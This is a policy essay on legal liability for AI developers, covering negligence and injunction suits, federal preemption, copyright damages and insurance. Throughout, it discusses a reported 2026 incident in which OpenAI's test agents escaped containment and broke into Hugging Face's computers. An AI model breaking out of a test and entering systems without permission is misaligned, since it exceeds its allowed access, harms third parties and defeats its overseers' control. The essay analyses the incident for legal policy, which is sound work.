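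The incident also shows how far Weil's plan is from current law. Suppose Hugging Face proved a $2 million loss, and a jury decided that the test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. For a developer worth $500 billion, the uncollectable part of that risk comes to $950 million, and the award would be higher if most such tests go wrong without giving anyone grounds to sue. An award of that size would get a board's attention, but it is 475 times the victim's loss. Under current law, at a ratio of nine to one, the jury could add $18 million, and only if it found that OpenAI had been reckless.

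Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over the break-in in a San Francisco Superior Court case dated 29 September 2026. The suit relies mainly on California's computer-crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused its agents to, and took or used data. It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

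The case could become an early test of California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but barring that defence doesn't establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But on the published timeline, OpenAI's staff began to notice signs of the escape only after the attack had ended. The computer-crime law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer. LASST was not the victim, so OpenAI will presumably argue that LASST has no right to sue.

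A state has less difficulty with this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of lacking proper safeguards, endangering state and private computer systems and stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The stonewalling claim is valuable because it seeks to penalize concealment itself. If Bonta wins on it, developers will have a reason to be open with investigators, which will partly offset the incentive Ramakrishnan worries about.

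### The suit to block further frontier development

A court order can avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it can stop a dangerous activity before anyone has been hurt and does not depend on what the defendant can pay. On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked for a very broad order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the case, and LASST's lawyers are also working on it.

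The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them challenge a business practice that some other law forbids. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI as capable as people in most fields, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
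- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with the community's health or property.

To bring the claim, the nonprofits must have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, so the argument is credible. Showing that the practices are unlawful looks harder. Hacking is a crime, but no statute forbids a company from building a superintelligence, so for that part of the case the plaintiffs will have to rely on the much vaguer law of nuisance.

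The breadth of the order is probably the largest obstacle. A judge would be halting the main work of five companies, based on disputed predictions, while Congress considers bills on the same subject. Many judges would leave that decision to legislators. A narrower order, such as one barring hacking tests on machines with a route to the internet, would be easier to defend and would have applied to what went wrong in July. No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling.

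Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and quotes what Anthropic told prospective shareholders two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company lawyer who reads the complaint may well advise executives to say less about the risks, which is close to what Ramakrishnan fears.

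In September, Florida made a smaller request in its existing case over ChatGPT, asking the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. No other reported response to a lawsuit comes as close to the catastrophic-risk practices. The timing doesn't prove that Florida caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the fallout from its escaped agents. But the threat of an order limiting what it could develop may have worried the company more than any likely award of damages.

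Developers can also face a lawsuit for agreeing to slow down. In September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition law does not stop a company from pausing on its own, but it makes agreeing with rivals to pause together legally risky. A company that fears losing its lead may be unwilling to pause without such an agreement.

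## Liability shields, damage caps and federal preemption

A legislature can abolish a tort claim by statute, even while the case is under way. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Congress cannot reopen a judgment once the appeals are over. Most of the suits against AI developers are far from that point, so a federal law passed in 2027 could still end them.

Lawmakers have four main ways to limit a claim. Suppose an AI model escapes from a test and destroys $300 million worth of a hospital chain's records:

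- Immunity: the law bars the suit, however careless the developer was.
- A damages cap: the chain can win, but it collects no more than a fixed sum, such as $10 million.
- A safe harbour: the developer owes nothing if it proves that it followed an approved standard, for example by running the test on isolated machines.
- Preemption: federal law displaces state law. If Congress displaces only state AI statutes, the chain can still sue for negligence. If it displaces state tort law too, the chain needs a federal claim instead.

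A damages cap weakens the incentive to prevent harm most when the potential harm is largest. The hypothetical $500 billion developer with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe already has an expected loss of only $500 million a year, and a $1 billion cap would cut that to $1 million. A safe harbour could reward containment more reliably than juries do, but only if its standard requires containment.

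### Tobacco, guns and vaccines

Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against American cigarette makers and collected nothing, largely because the companies could argue that people chose to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The companies' defence was much weaker against the states, which had not made that choice. The suits also forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

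In June 1997 the tobacco companies offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation of cigarettes in return for protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, which only Congress could grant. A Senate bill raised the payments and reduced the protection, so the companies opposed it, and it failed in June 1998. On 23 November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise, and to close the industry's lobbying institute, none of which Congress had required.

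The settlement did little to change cigarettes themselves. The Food and Drug Administration had no power over their contents until Congress passed a statute in 2009. The payments also rose and fell with cigarette sales, which gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival.

New Orleans tried the same strategy on gun makers in October 1998, and more than 30 cities and counties brought similar suits. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to put locks on its guns and supervise its dealers more closely. Customers boycotted the company, and the other large manufacturers refused to sign. On 26 October 2005 President George W. Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. The act also required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind.

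The Act has exceptions, including one for a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used that exception to sue Remington under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, and Remington's insurers paid $73 million in 2022. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Congress did not replace the lost suits with oversight by a regulator, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no authority over the design of guns.

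Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers but set up a fund to compensate injured people. In the early 1980s parents sued over injuries that they blamed on the whooping-cough vaccine. According to the Supreme Court, two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988 injured people have had to apply to a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, before they can sue. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. It has paid more than $5 billion. Someone who turns down its award can still sue, but not over the vaccine's design.

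Whether an industry got a liability shield depended mostly on its standing in Congress. Cigarette makers sought one after their own documents had disgraced them, and they failed. Gun makers, who had millions of loyal voters behind them, got one, as did vaccine makers, who could credibly warn that children would go without vaccines. The shield's effect on safety depended on who still oversaw the industry. Federal regulators continued to license vaccines and inspect factories, and the 1986 Act required doctors and manufacturers to report injuries.

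No federal agency licenses AI models or inspects the companies that build them, so a liability shield passed in December 2026 would resemble the gun Act much more than the vaccine Act. If it covered crimes by users, as the gun Act does, it would probably end the suits over the shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge and reduce the pressure on developers to watch for users who are planning attacks. It would not protect a developer whose own model broke into another company during a test, because no criminal would have misused the model.

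### Attempts to override state AI laws

| Measure | Effect on ordinary tort claims | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Disputed | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 |
| Executive order of December 2025 | None directly | In force, but it cannot displace state law by itself |
| Justice Department's support for xAI against Colorado | None | Colorado has repealed the law at issue |
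| Great American AI Act | Probably little | A June 2026 draft, not enacted |
| California's SB 813 | A defence for developers that follow a standard | Appears not to have become law |
| RISE Act | Immunity from many suits in return for disclosure | Not enacted |
| AI LEAD Act | Adds a federal claim and keeps stronger state law | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Adds liability and keeps stronger state law | A discussion draft |

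The House passed the moratorium in May 2025. The Senate's version removed an exception for criminal liability and tied the ban to federal broadband money, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. A critique on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee argued that a clause meant to preserve civil liability would have preserved none of it, and that AI companies would have escaped all accountability under state law for 10 years.

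Proposals for this kind of ban often exempt "generally applicable" laws, and whether tort claims survive depends on how courts interpret that phrase. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, concludes that the exemption would probably not protect California's SB 53, which singles out AI companies, and that courts might take years to settle the harder cases. Negligence law is more likely to survive than almost any other law because it applies to everyone, not just AI developers.

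The Supreme Court has drawn fine distinctions about when federal law blocks state tort suits. In 2002 it allowed a suit over a boat motor that had no propeller guard, because Congress had displaced only a state "law or regulation", which did not include judge-made tort law. In 2008 it rejected a suit over a heart catheter that burst, because the medical device statute displaced state "requirements", a term the Court read to include tort law. In 2000 it blocked a suit over a missing airbag, even though the statute expressly preserved tort liability, because the suit conflicted with the regulator's plan to phase in airbags. If a federal AI agency approves a developer's safeguards, the developer may be able to make the same argument.

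Congress again rejected preemption in December 2025 by removing a provision against state AI laws from the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Kennedys. Trump signed his executive order the same month. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* calls the order a statement of intent and notes that only federal law can displace state law. The administration therefore has to persuade courts that particular state laws are unconstitutional or conflict with existing federal law.

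Its first target was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the law. A stay in the case rested on xAI's constitutional arguments, not the executive order, according to LawSnap (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. Like the Colorado law, this ban had little to do with catastrophic risk. The judge was still considering an injunction when Constantin (2026) reported on the dispute in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

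The order has had more effect on bills that never passed. The White House got Tennessee lawmakers to gut a bill on frontier models, and a Missouri bill on AI liability drew warnings that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. The administration let states go ahead with rules protecting children from companion chatbots, so its pressure has fallen hardest on the laws most relevant to catastrophic risk.

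The Justice Department is also trying to end a private lawsuit directly. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines powering a data centre in Mississippi. In June the department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the plant is critical to the economy and the armed forces (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In October it asked the judge to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, arguing that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive. The court had not ruled when Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) appeared. Even if the argument succeeds, it should not block parents from suing under state tort law over their child's death, since they are not enforcing a federal statute.

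A more direct threat to tort claims came in March 2026, when the White House asked Congress to shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on developer liability (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June, was narrower. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That description covers SB 53 but not negligence law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but judged that it would be harmful overall unless Congress fixed its preemption provision.

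In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a similar trade that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but rule out state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, the three leading frontier AI proposals all left stronger state laws in place, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift. Trahan, who had co-written the June draft, sponsors one of the three.

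### Bills that would let more people sue

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Hawley compared it to letting parents sue when a defective toy car injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

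The senators' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes several provisions that matter for catastrophic risk. The Act defines developers to include companies that build a system for their own use, so it might cover internal models that ordinary product liability misses. If the developer is insolvent, a victim could sue the business that deployed the system instead. That would make more money available after a disaster and give large customers a reason to ask how safe a model is before they buy it. The Act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and would apply to new suits over injuries that happened before it became law.

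The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 that includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule in July if it covered purely financial losses. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

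Trahan has drafted a narrower bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The July break-in has evidently led some legislators to want liability law to protect more people. Hawley's 2025 bill was about children and consumers, while the 2026 proposals also address third parties attacked by a model.

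### Whether developers should have a shield

Supporters of preemption argue that a model is the same product in every state and that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. State rules could differ widely, as two bills from 2025 show. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill that could have made even developers that had taken considerable care pay for some injuries to non-users, while California's SB 813 would have protected developers that followed third-party standards. Judges without technical training might also decide important questions badly. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that new liability, including under the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy.

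There is a reasonable case for uniform rules on how to build and test a model. The case is weaker for tort law, since makers of cars and medicines have long sold the same product under 50 states' rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours a national standard for developers, makes roughly this distinction in a draft statute that would displace state rules on designing, training and releasing models but keep the common law and consumer protection.

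The best safety argument for a liability shield is that it could remove developers' incentive not to look for dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) describe a "carrot" approach, in which developers receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers protection from many civil suits if they made certain disclosures, according to an NBC report copied by NBC News Clone.

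The danger is that the conditions for earning the protection may be too weak. Publishing a document about a model takes little effort, and a developer could do it and still run hacking tests on machines connected to the internet. A standard that required isolated machines and an outside team's attempt to break out would be much more valuable. But it would need frequent revision, because a precaution that contains this year's models may not contain next year's, and a developer inside the safe harbour has no legal reason to do more than the standard requires. If private certifiers compete for developers' business, they also have a reason to be lenient.

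A narrower exchange would avoid most of this. A statute could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's own test results as evidence of carelessness if the developer reported the danger promptly and acted on it. The rest of negligence law would stay the same. For severe harms, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly thinks that liability without a blanket safe harbour would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but it concedes that nobody has yet turned that principle into a workable standard.

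For now, developers would be unwise to count on a liability shield. Congress has rejected preemption twice, tort law would probably have survived most versions of it, and the leading bills would now increase liability. State legislatures are a less obvious threat to these lawsuits. California's could narrow the law behind most of the chatbot suits without federal action, and states have already shown some reluctance to make developers pay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier bills that followed in three states dropped its liability provisions in favour of transparency.

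## Copyright suits and their small bearing on safety

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. No other developer has publicly agreed to pay as much over how it built a model. No author had to show that the piracy had cost them sales. Copyright suits put real pressure on developers, but very little of that pressure concerns how they manage catastrophic risk.

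### How the sums get so large

A copyright owner who registered in time can ask for statutory damages without proving a loss, as a negligence plaintiff must. Congress lets the judge or jury award $750 to $30,000 for each work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. The total therefore depends mainly on how many works the defendant copied, and a company training a language model wants to copy as many as it can.

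A class action multiplies the sum again, because a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and in July 2025 Judge William Alsup let them represent the owners of hundreds of thousands of pirated books. The final list had about 482,000 books.

| Damages per book | Total for 482,000 books |
| --- | --- |
| $750 (minimum) | $362 million |
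| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 per cent of the maximum. The maximum would have been about 40 per cent of the company's value, which investors had just put at $183 billion. If a trial could have ended only in the minimum or the maximum, settling had the lower expected cost as long as Anthropic put the chance of the maximum above 1.6 per cent. It settled 13 months after the authors sued and about three months before the trial date.

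A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. By then owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that she rejected objections that the settlement was too small.

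Music publishers are asking for more. They accuse Anthropic of copying over 20,000 songs, which at $150,000 each comes to the $3 billion in the headline of Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. In November 2026, a judge dismissed claims over that many songs but let the publishers amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

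*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. Damages would total $8.1 billion at the minimum rate and $1.6 trillion at the maximum. OpenAI can point out that the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. If each day's newspaper counted as one work and contained 100 of the articles, the minimum would fall to $81 million.

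### What the courts have decided

Developers mostly rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" purpose, one that differs in kind from the original's, counts heavily in the defendant's favour.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case brought by book authors, Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He also ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, even where Anthropic later paid for authorised copies, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him calling the piracy of books that were on sale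 "inherently, irredeemably infringing", though he added that he didn't need to decide the case on that rule. The case settled, so no appeal court reviewed these rulings.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta had made fair use of 13 authors' books, because they had no evidence of harm to the market for their work (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). He suggested that authors might win in future by showing that AI-written books were flooding the market. In June 2026 the 13 authors asked for permission to appeal (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Meta still faces related suits over how it obtained books, and the first trial is due on 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026).

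*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* led to the first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes, or short summaries of legal points, in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. A trial judge found in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026 (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). But the judges said this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and Ross had used the headnotes to compete directly with their owner.

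The next big decision should come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling *New York Times v. OpenAI* together with about a dozen similar cases. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by early December.

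Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its main claim over training, since it could not show that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. It won only a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks in some generated images, and later got permission to appeal. A week after the London ruling, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model able to reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs contained copies of them. That judgment could also be appealed.

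### What the suits teach a developer to do

| Conduct that lowers the copyright bill | Cases that reward it | Nearest catastrophic-risk practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying books instead of downloading pirated ones | *Bartz*, the remaining Meta suits | None |
| Paying for licences | *Ross*, possibly *New York Times* | None |
| Stopping a model from reciting protected text | *GEMA*, *Bartz*, the music publishers' suits | Monitoring, loosely |
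| Recording where training data came from | The remaining Meta suits | Outside review, loosely |
| Training in another country | *Getty* | None |

Developers do respond to copyright pressure. By early 2024, months before the authors sued, Anthropic had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons, and it later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In January 2025 it promised music publishers that it would keep the filters that stop its models from reciting lyrics. A copyright plaintiff can say exactly what the company should have done, and the precaution is usually cheap. For example, buying 482,000 books at $20 each would have cost less than $10 million.

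A developer's copyright liability doesn't depend on how it manages catastrophic risks. If OpenAI had run its July 2026 hacking test on isolated machines, it would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but its liability to the *New York Times* would be the same.

### Whether copyright helps safety indirectly

**Records of training data.** An auditor with a good catalogue of a model's training data can check whether it includes papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and the developer can use the catalogue to leave those papers out next time. But a catalogue made for copyright lawyers lists titles, owners and sources. It doesn't have to identify dangerous texts, most of which are legal to buy. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, whatever American courts decide.

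Fear of creating evidence can discourage record-keeping as well as safety tests. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data deleted around 13 July 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). The *Kadrey* authors had sued on 7 July, though the deletion may have an innocent explanation.

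Some people who worry about AI would welcome anything that delays more powerful models. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that a copyright loss for OpenAI could "affect, delay, or restrict" the development of AI.

The damages so far are too small to slow AI training. Anthropic had raised $13 billion just before it settled, and the settlement was a single payment for past copying, so it doesn't grow with the size of the next training run. A requirement to license all training text could have a larger effect. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, argues that licensing can work for millions of rights but not billions, so no market will ever cover the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that a frontier model needs. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that robust licensing markets already exist.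 If Sag is right, a clear defeat for OpenAI could slow American training considerably. The *Times* has also asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its work.

Even that would be a poor safety measure, because it would slow careful and careless developers alike and favour whichever company could afford the most licences or best hide its copying. Developers in countries with looser copyright rules would keep going. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make models safer, and copyright law gives nobody a reason to do that.

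**Disclosure in court.** The October order also requires Meta to name everyone who approved downloading the plaintiffs' works from pirate libraries, including whoever approved one acquisition within its AI research lab. Managers who have seen this may think harder before approving something reckless. This is the most persuasive of the indirect arguments because it could affect a company's decisions on any subject.

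Plaintiffs can demand only evidence relevant to their claims, however, so a copyright suit will reveal who approved a download but not who approved a badly isolated hacking test. A judge refused in September 2026 to make OpenAI and Anthropic supply evidence on torrenting, licensing and markets for the suits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). Much of what plaintiffs obtain stays confidential. When Meta mistakenly handed over its unredacted licence with Fox Corporation, the October order required the plaintiffs to destroy their copies.

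Disclosure orders can even weaken safety monitoring, because they give developers a reason to delete logs that their safety staff need. In the *Times* case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

A filter that stops a model from reciting a song runs at the same point in the system as one that stops it from explaining how to grow anthrax, and the same engineers could maintain both. The difficulty differs, because a lyrics filter looks for a close match with a known text, while a weapons filter has to recognise a dangerous idea in new wording. Neither filter would stop an agent from breaking into a server.

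*GEMA* might be more useful here. If the copy is inside the model, filtering the output doesn't remove it, so the developer has to prevent the model from memorising the lyrics or remove them afterwards. Methods for doing this could help remove knowledge of pathogens, although removing nine songs is much easier.

The benefits to safety are modest, and the loss is probably small as well. The $1.5 billion would have paid 1,000 safety researchers $500,000 a year for three years, but there is no reason to think that Anthropic would otherwise have spent it on safety. A general counsel preparing for a $72 billion trial has less time for the head of safety, but a company that can raise $13 billion at once doesn't have to choose between lawyers and researchers. The loss would be larger at a developer short of cash, where spending that brings in no revenue is the easiest to cut.

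### How long the pressure will last

Copyright is more durable than most other grounds for suing AI developers. It rests on a federal statute, so the campaign to override state AI laws doesn't affect it. Newspapers, record companies and film studios also have money and long experience of lobbying, which the families suing over chatbots lack. Copyright owners filed eight new suits over AI in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

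The White House has sided with the developers but cannot end the cases. On 1 September the Justice Department told Judge Stein that the public benefits of training on copyrighted material "far outweigh any competitive harm" (ABC News 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). It also argued that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The filing surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026, *Scoop*). Sag, who agrees with most of it, notes that the judge is free to ignore it.

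If the Supreme Court eventually holds that training is fair use, most of the largest copyright claims will disappear. Claims over pirated copies and recited lyrics would probably survive, but developers can avoid those by buying their books and filtering their outputs. Once developers do that, those claims would no longer put pressure on them.

### What safety law could borrow from copyright

Copyright has almost no bearing on safety, but its method of setting damages would suit containment well. A legislature could set damages of $750 to $150,000 for every computer that a developer's model enters without permission, with no need to prove a loss. This would avoid the limit on claims for purely financial loss, which may stop Hugging Face from suing in negligence. A developer would owe between $75 million and $15 billion if its model got into 100,000 computers, and nothing if its tests stayed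 on isolated machines.

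## Insurers as a source of safety requirements

A company that expects lawsuits usually buys insurance against them, and the insurer then stands to lose money if the company is careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites estimates that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims. An insurer that may have to pay for a developer's accident could therefore require safety work that Congress has not, an arrangement scholars call regulation by insurance.

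### How an insurer can make a client safer or more careless

An insurer can charge careful clients less, or require clients to pay the first part of any loss (a deductible). It can send inspectors, insist on a particular precaution, and refuse to pay if the client broke a promise to take it. It can also decline to sell a policy. Insurers sometimes pay for research that no single client would fund. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

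The drawback of insurance is moral hazard, where a client takes less care because somebody else will pay. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $300 million. Isolating its test machines would halve that chance and cost $1 million a year. This would reduce the expected loss by $3 million a year, but how much of that the developer saves depends on its insurance.

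| Insurance terms | Developer's yearly saving from isolation | Worth $1 million to the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $3 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed price | $0 | No |
| Fixed price, $50 million deductible | $0.5 million | No |
| Fixed price, $150 million deductible | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a price that follows the risk | $3 million | Yes |

Even the best policy in the table gives the developer only as much incentive to isolate the machines as having no insurance. Insurance makes a company safer than it would be uninsured only if something was already making it careless. For example, if this developer had just $50 million to lose, isolation would save it $0.5 million a year without insurance, so it would leave the machines online. A law requiring it to buy full cover at a price based on its risk would restore the whole $3 million incentive. But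 the insurer would need inspectors or honest records to tell whether the machines are isolated.

### Trout's two-step model

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI. The company did not fund his paper, but it would probably gain if lawmakers decided that AI developers needed more insurance.

Trout first looks for what makes an industry careless before anyone insures it, because this limits how much insurance could improve safety. He then asks whether insurers will work hard enough to achieve that improvement and outweigh the moral hazard they create.

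He identifies several problems in frontier AI that insurers could correct. Developers are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive and its results help rivals that did not pay for it, so each company does too little. A disaster at one developer could ruin the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but each would bear only part of that damage. Technology start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and a race favours whoever most underestimates the danger, much as an auction favours the bidder who overvalues the prize.

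In his account, developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe is less of a problem than it seems. He asked whether developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most insurance a single company can buy. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought most of the start-ups could not, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might raise more money. Anthropic has since raised a huge amount. Inability to pay becomes a problem again for damage far above $20 billion, but no insurer would cover that damage anyway.

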